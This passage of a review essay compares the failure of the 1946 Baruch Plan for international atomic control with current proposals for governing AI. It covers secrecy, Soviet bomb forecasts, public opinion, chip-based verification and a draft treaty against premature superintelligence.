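| October 1945 | Szilard, to Congress | In perhaps 6 years |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | In 15 to 20 years, if they worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | In 5 years |
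| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1948 | The physicist Arthur Compton | In 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
| August 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Most probably in mid-1953 |

Everyone in the table expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, which supports Zaidi and Dafoe's complaint that secrecy led to bad judgment. But he also thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, including the shortage of uranium and the damage to their industry. Groves failed to allow for Stalin's ability to overcome these problems by starving the civilian economy and taking factories from Eastern Europe. He also seems to have ignored Soviet espionage, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

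Zaidi and Dafoe overstate Groves's influence when they write that he imposed his view on the American government. He did help to persuade Truman, who thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks. But the intelligence analysts never gave an estimate close to Groves's twenty years. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they still expected a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, and their error had a different source from his.

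In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was producing uranium metal, so the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts had this secret information but misjudged it, preferring to trust pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviets had too little ore. Steury considers overconfidence as an explanation, along with the analysts' scientific training, which may have left them unused to evidence from spies.

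Secrecy did clearly harm military planning. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities with 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. Zaidi and Dafoe compare this total of 196 with the roughly 7 bombs the United States had at the end of the year. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 11 for 1946, but either count is far below 196.

The gap is harder to interpret, because Zaidi and Dafoe first describe the 196 bombs as the number the airmen would require and elsewhere as the number the planners assumed they had. If it was a requirement, the planners may just have been asking for more bombs. Two other episodes are better evidence that officials didn't know the size of the stockpile. Curtis LeMay, a senior air officer, complained in 1946 that secrecy about the stockpile made planning difficult, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David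 Lilienthal told him how few bombs there were.

Congress knew little more. Senator Brien McMahon was the main author of the law that governed atomic energy. In a 1949 speech, he asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only a few officials could answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

### The spy scandal of 1946

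Fears about the security of the "atomic secret" grew sharply after 3 February 1946, when the columnist Drew Pearson reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Groves may have leaked the sensational stories that followed, though some historians suspect the FBI. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the news greatly weakened support for international control among the public and officials. It also made Truman unwilling to back civilian control of atomic energy at home. Even scientists became more hesitant, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge for disloyalty.

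The spy scandal did not stop the push for international control of atomic energy or for civilian control at home. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report the next month, and in August Truman signed a law that put civilians in charge of the American atomic program. Historians also disagree about how much the spying affected American policy towards Moscow.

The idea of a single secret was mistaken. Time reported that the Atomic Scientists of Chicago said the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible at all, and that the Smyth Report, the government's official account of the project, had shown other countries which approaches to follow. Groves had supported publishing the report in August 1945, partly to define what officials could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police then printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Szilard and Lilienthal, who usually opposed secrecy,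 attacked the report for revealing too much because they wanted to discredit the army's management of atomic energy. People on both sides took whatever position on secrecy helped them in the fight over who would control the technology.

### What the public wanted

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy hinders cooperation partly because people who are not in on the secret are often more favorable to cooperating. The polls they cite give this little support. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the secret would not last long. In October only 17% wanted the bomb controlled through the UN Security Council, while 67% wanted the leading countries to agree never to use it in war.

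The difference may reflect how much Americans would have had to give up under each option. They could promise not to use the bomb and still keep their weapons and their knowledge. Control through the Security Council would have meant giving authority to a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto. The popular option was much closer to Stimson's covenant than to anything in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

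Support for continuing to make atomic bombs rose from 61% in May 1946 to 70% in a later Gallup poll, which Time reported. But over a slightly longer period, the share who thought that developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% to 55%. Many people paid little attention. Eberhart (2020) reported that in surveys from the years of the American monopoly, at least a quarter of people could not say when other countries would have the bomb. She thought that those who ignored news about its control did so mostly because it seemed remote from their daily lives.

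The evidence that politicians cared what the public thought is stronger. Public pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Baruch worried about the smallest shifts in support for his plan, and his team used the press to leak its objections to the Soviet counterproposal.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that advocates should run publicity campaigns and recruit well-known supporters. This is reasonable advice, but opponents can do the same, and Groves did it well. They also concede in a footnote that secrecy sometimes helps negotiators, because it allows gestures that a hawkish public would punish, and they include Richard Nixon's approach to China among their examples. The polls of 1945 fit this footnote better than the general claim about a cooperative public.

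### The scientists in politics

The atomic scientists were better forecasters than Groves, at least as a group. In reports of November 1944 and June 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists warned that an arms race could follow and that secrecy would not prevent it. They expected the Soviets to have a bomb within a few years. But some eminent scientists, including Compton, guessed wrong. In a 1948 letter that Gordin quotes, J. Robert Oppenheimer expected the Soviets to be without a bomb "for a long time to come".

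For a few months the scientists also had political influence. About thirty went to Washington to lobby between October and December 1945, and they gave interviews and radio talks across the country. But many officials thought they were childish about politics. The diplomat George Kennan compared them to six-year-olds, and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a bad meeting. They were unprepared for the spy scandal and Baruch's appointment, and they had no allies close enough to Truman to change his mind.

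Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from this that experts should learn politics and find allies, and that shaping political debate may be worth more than doing a little more research. But some of their own evidence suggests that the scientists, though they needed political skill, also had technical work to do that nobody else could have done. They cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists in 1946 spent far more energy on the domestic atomic law than on examining plans for international control. As a result, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which wrongly relied on denaturing, received less criticism from the people best able to give it.

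### Baruch and the fight at home

The dispute over the domestic law was about whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy. In October 1945 two members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had largely drafted. It would have given the military a strong role and set heavy penalties for security breaches. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most atomic scientists opposed it and helped McMahon write a civilian alternative, which became law on 1 August 1946.

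International control suffered because it was debated at the same time as the domestic bill. Republicans and conservatives who sided with the military on the bill also tended to share the military's hostility to an international agreement. The scientists had quarrelled among themselves and had less time for the UN negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe think the divisions might have been milder if the two debates had not overlapped, or if the domestic one had come after the international one. That is plausible, but the UN talks dragged on until 1949, so waiting for them to end would have left the domestic question open for a long time.

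Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, in the middle of this fight, because he wanted someone acceptable to Congress and to conservatives. He gave Baruch the power to make policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. He chose friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers, and Truman soon regretted appointing him.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the appointment as an example of muddled policymaking driven by domestic politics. But Truman was also doing what they recommend, bringing doubtful groups into the coalition. Byrnes had failed because he ignored Congress, and Truman corrected that mistake by choosing a man Congress liked. The result was a plan that the Soviets were even less likely to accept. An advocate who follows the advice on coalitions could easily gain support at home in the same way but have less to offer other countries.

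To improve policymaking, Zaidi and Dafoe want officials to hear a wider range of views and give experts a larger part in decisions. This advice rests more on general good sense than on this case, because the American government did not consistently follow it. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that clearer policymaking would have rescued the talks, so better procedures would probably matter more in a dispute where the parties were already close to a deal.

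### The risks of cooperation and the case for war

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways that merely negotiating could hurt the United States. It would have less freedom to use the bomb as a diplomatic threat while the talks lasted, and it might reveal how few bombs it had. If the talks failed, the government would disappoint the public. Direct bargaining with Moscow could also offend allies, as it did in late 1945. They cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thinks Truman lost a bargaining advantage when he committed himself to control without getting anything in return.

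The United States may have had little leverage to lose. Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but it did not. The United States also kept building bombs throughout the talks.

Soviet officials had their own fears that openness might weaken the regime, and the physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation to the UN, thought that any international authority would in practice be American. Neither country got as far as giving up plants or weapons, so the case is better evidence of what officials feared from cooperation than of what they would have lost by it.

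Some people preferred war. The internationalist Ely Culbertson agreed with the generals who wanted to use force while the American atomic monopoly lasted. In 1947 the political scientist James Burnham called for subversion to bring down the Soviet state, and air strikes if that failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener remembered him going further and arguing for an atomic attack before the Soviets had their own bomb.

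None of this became policy. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles. They also hoped to contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid to Europe. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army overran much of Europe. The United States also had few bombs and little information about targets.

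Zaidi and Dafoe are right that respectable people took preventive war seriously, but the government never formally proposed it, as it did international control. Public support grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb. They also write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but he had left office that January, months before the test.

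Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for encouraging fear and belligerence, and the spy scandal supports this. But their explanation of why there was no war complicates the argument. They think that reliable information about the Soviet programme might have provoked an attack, and that confidence in a long American monopoly made hawks less eager for one. Groves's forecast overestimated the length of that monopoly by about sixteen years, and the error may have helped to keep the peace.

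## How far do these lessons carry over to AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan because they expected governments to face similar choices over AI. They also saw similarities beyond the rivalry between states. Many influential people in the 1940s believed that atomic energy could destroy humanity, nobody was sure what it would do, and the science was difficult and moving fast. But they also listed eleven differences, and several of these look different in late 2026 than they did in 2021.

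Two of the differences between atomic energy and AI have grown. States paid for and ran atomic research in its first decades, while companies build most AI. Atomic energy had no clear economic value before 1951, whereas AI was already a major industry when Zaidi and Dafoe were writing. The strongest models now come from companies, and more than a billion people use AI. A government that restricted it would be taking something away from voters and firms, whereas the American offer to hand over Hanford would have taken little from either. Civil aviation is the closer precedent in this respect, because airlines already had owners and customers.

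Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more international, widely held and public than atomic technology, which is now only partly true. Anyone can download capable models, and the best of these, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. But the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Outsiders who doubt a company's account of its models lack the facts, as Groves's critics did, so the lesson about secrecy applies to AI better than one would have guessed in 2021. Secrecy also may not protect a lead for long. Hatz reports that Ord (2022), who studied the Manhattan Project, expects key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

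Their view of today's great powers was probably too hopeful. They thought that the United States and the Soviet Union had more sharply opposed interests than today's powers and knew less about each other. The point about knowledge still holds, since large data centres are now visible by satellite. But the Americans and Soviets of 1945 had just won a war together, while Washington has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on Zaidi's book and two others, Chesterman (2025) observes that realists commonly describe AI as an arms race between the West and a rising China.

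The other differences mostly make control harder. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, while the risk of AI accidents can seem subtle or fantastic, and no AI disaster has yet affected opinion as much. A nuclear power also gains little from extra bombs once it can survive an attack and strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau in the strategic value of AI, and none has appeared since, so it is hard to say when rivals could both safely stop.

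### Chips in place of uranium

Verification was another difference. A nuclear test is hard to hide, and governments can control the supply chain for bomb materials without disrupting much other industry. Researchers have since looked for something equally tangible in AI, and most have settled on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because it is physical and few firms make it. Baker (2023), whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks that checks on chips could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear verification has been.

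A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the fullest use of this idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures about 90% of those chips. They measure computing power in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s from its size, heat and power supply. Finding one with 1,000 is less certain, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

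Controlling AI through chips has two weaknesses that controlling uranium lacked. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors cannot detect them in the same way, and anyone can copy a trained model once its owner has released it. A third weakness is that better algorithms could reduce the need for compute. This has a parallel in the 1940s, when planners assumed that uranium was rare and prospectors then found plenty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work of about 1,300 today after four years. For this reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal Report left most research to nations.

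### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

AI governance researchers have mostly used Zaidi and Dafoe's paper as a source of history. Ho and colleagues cite it this way in their 2023 study of international institutions for AI. Hatz gives it more prominence in her review, where it is one of the main works on the early years of a dangerous technology.

She searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the web for English-language works that combined terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", and followed up their reference lists. She included only works that drew on nuclear history or theory to say something about governing AI, and left out those that made no recommendations or discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth.

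Hatz finds three uses for the comparison in the 43 works. It provides warnings, precedents for bold ideas, and concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, adapt the concept of mutual assured destruction to AI. In their version, each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. The comparison can be useful even where it does not hold, because researchers can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

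That is a good defence of studying the history, though her selection rules favour it. Authors who examine a nuclear case to advise on AI have usually already decided that doing so is worthwhile, and her rules would probably have excluded a short article arguing otherwise. She does set out the critics' objections that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private firms do much of the work, that experts disagree about the danger, and that the technology changes too fast. Many of these critics have in mind a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and has had trouble enforcing its rules. The objections are strong against that proposal but much weaker against Zaidi and Dafoe's use of the past, which is to study how officials behave under pressure.

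### Was the Baruch Plan unfair or impossible?

Authors who accept the comparison still disagree about what the Baruch Plan teaches. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. By Hatz's summary, they infer that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe would agree about how the plan looked to the Soviets, but they think a fairer plan would probably have failed too, given Stalin's determination and the dangers of inspection.

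Which reading is right affects what diplomats should work on. If the terms were the main problem, negotiators can fix much of it in the talks, for example by having both sides give up comparable things at the same time. If the circumstances were the problem, fair terms are still worth having, but more depends on work outside the talks, such as developing inspection methods that reveal less.

The two readings are closer than they first appear. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe also list equal strength among the circumstances that might have saved international control. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Scher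 and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on much until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like, and it is hard to see what that balance could be without a plateau.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion in 2024, when they revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. Hatz reports that they admit this would reduce national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but think new technologies may require something on that scale. They also describe a milder scheme called "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow norms on its use and share the benefits. This might need less intrusive inspection, but it would leave those states ahead of everyone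 else, so critics could call it unfair, as Boudreaux and colleagues call the Baruch Plan.

### Companies and the United Nations

Zaidi's book mentions AI only once. According to Chesterman, Zaidi writes on the last page that AI, like aviation and atomic energy, can bring economic growth, arms races and possibly human extinction. Chesterman goes further and sees technological internationalism continuing in proposals for global experts to govern AI. He argued for an international AI agency in 2021.

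He now sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General backed the idea of an AI watchdog in 2023, but the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. In it, they requested only a proposal for an office that would coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources.

His deeper worry is that states may no longer be the most important parties. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked in 2022. Yet organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to involving companies directly, and often strongly opposed to it. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024, it merely encouraged the private sector to obey the law. Chesterman says that users have an interest in restraining AI, but the leverage to do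 so belongs to companies that have no interest in limiting their profits.

This usefully corrects the nuclear comparison, but may overstate how helpless governments are. A data centre stands on a state's territory and draws power from its grid. Chesterman himself notes that China broke up some of its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 and was willing to bear the cost. His evidence suggests that Western governments lack the will to control their companies more than they lack the means.

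Scher and colleagues assume this. Under their draft treaty, only states would be parties, and each would have to control the firms within its borders. They suggest that the American government could even take over data centres, with compensation, under its power to acquire private property for public purposes. The companies would not formally have to agree to anything, but they could lobby against the treaty. Airlines' interests similarly shaped national positions on civil aviation.

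### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, where each would have a veto. States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some companies were already using in 2025, and runs above 10²² would need approval. Within 120 days, states would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

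The paper takes its precedents mainly from agreements that governments concluded, such as the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the American-Soviet missile treaties, but the problems of 1946 are still a fair test of it.

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems, including the location and capacity of data centres. Next, they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods. The treaty would come into force in the fourth stage, and the last two stages would deal with making superintelligence safe and eventually building it.

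This order treats the two sides more equally than Baruch's did, because both would disclose the same kinds of facts and stop large training runs together. But each would still reveal where its data centres were before any limits bound the other side, so a government could collect the information and leave, much as the Americans could have done after the survey of Soviet uranium. The limits might also favour the United States. Scher and colleagues say their plan gives up the American lead in AI, but a Chinese negotiator might reply that it preserves the American lead in hardware. China is still building up its own chip industry, and the draft would restrict research on better chips and let either council member block transfers of chip-making equipment.

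Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. For training runs between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval, and the developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data. That would expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sites important to national security. This is sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the most doubt about the places a rival would most want to check.

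A surprise inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of the whole council. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. On this point the draft is closer to Gromyko's position than to Baruch's. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, whom the parties would promise to protect.

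Better technology may ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Chips could carry tamper-resistant devices that report what kind of work the chips are doing and little else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could withstand a state's covert attempts to cheat. Their plan doesn't depend on these devices, and would keep inspectors on site or chips switched off until the devices were ready. This is more careful than the approach of the planners of 1946, who built their scheme around denatured fuel.

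Another of their assumptions has held up poorly. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let the models run. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. Inspectors would now have to know what the models were working on, which would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues themselves warned that this might become impossible if governments waited.

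Enforcement under the draft would escalate from sanctions to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any party with credible evidence could act first and face the council's review afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. This gets around the veto, as Baruch wanted, though it mostly formalises what Henry Wallace said states could do anyway. The exposure of data centres is also part of the design, since Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly because they would be easier to disable.

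Such threats might work against a small country. They are less believable against the United States or China, since each has nuclear weapons and a strike could start a war. There might also be little warning. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had counted on about a year, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in under three hours. Dozens of existing models had already passed that limit, so passing it would not in itself produce a superintelligence, but nobody knows how much longer one would take. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI. They say dismantling the chips and the factories could extend the warning to a decade or more.

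The draft offers realists, who think in terms of national power, much more than the Atomic Development Authority did. No international body would own anything, both leading states would have a veto, and each would run its own verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, but believe leaders would have it if they understood the danger.

The history gives some reason to doubt this. American officials in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many still wanted to keep the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe found that most were looking no more than about ten years ahead and expected to win any arms race. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet and American industry to "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Scher and colleagues answer that a country can control a bomb but might not be able to control a superintelligence, so winning the race would be as bad as losing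 it. A realist who believed that would have a selfish reason to stop, but one who thought his own country could keep control would have the same reason to go on that Groves had.
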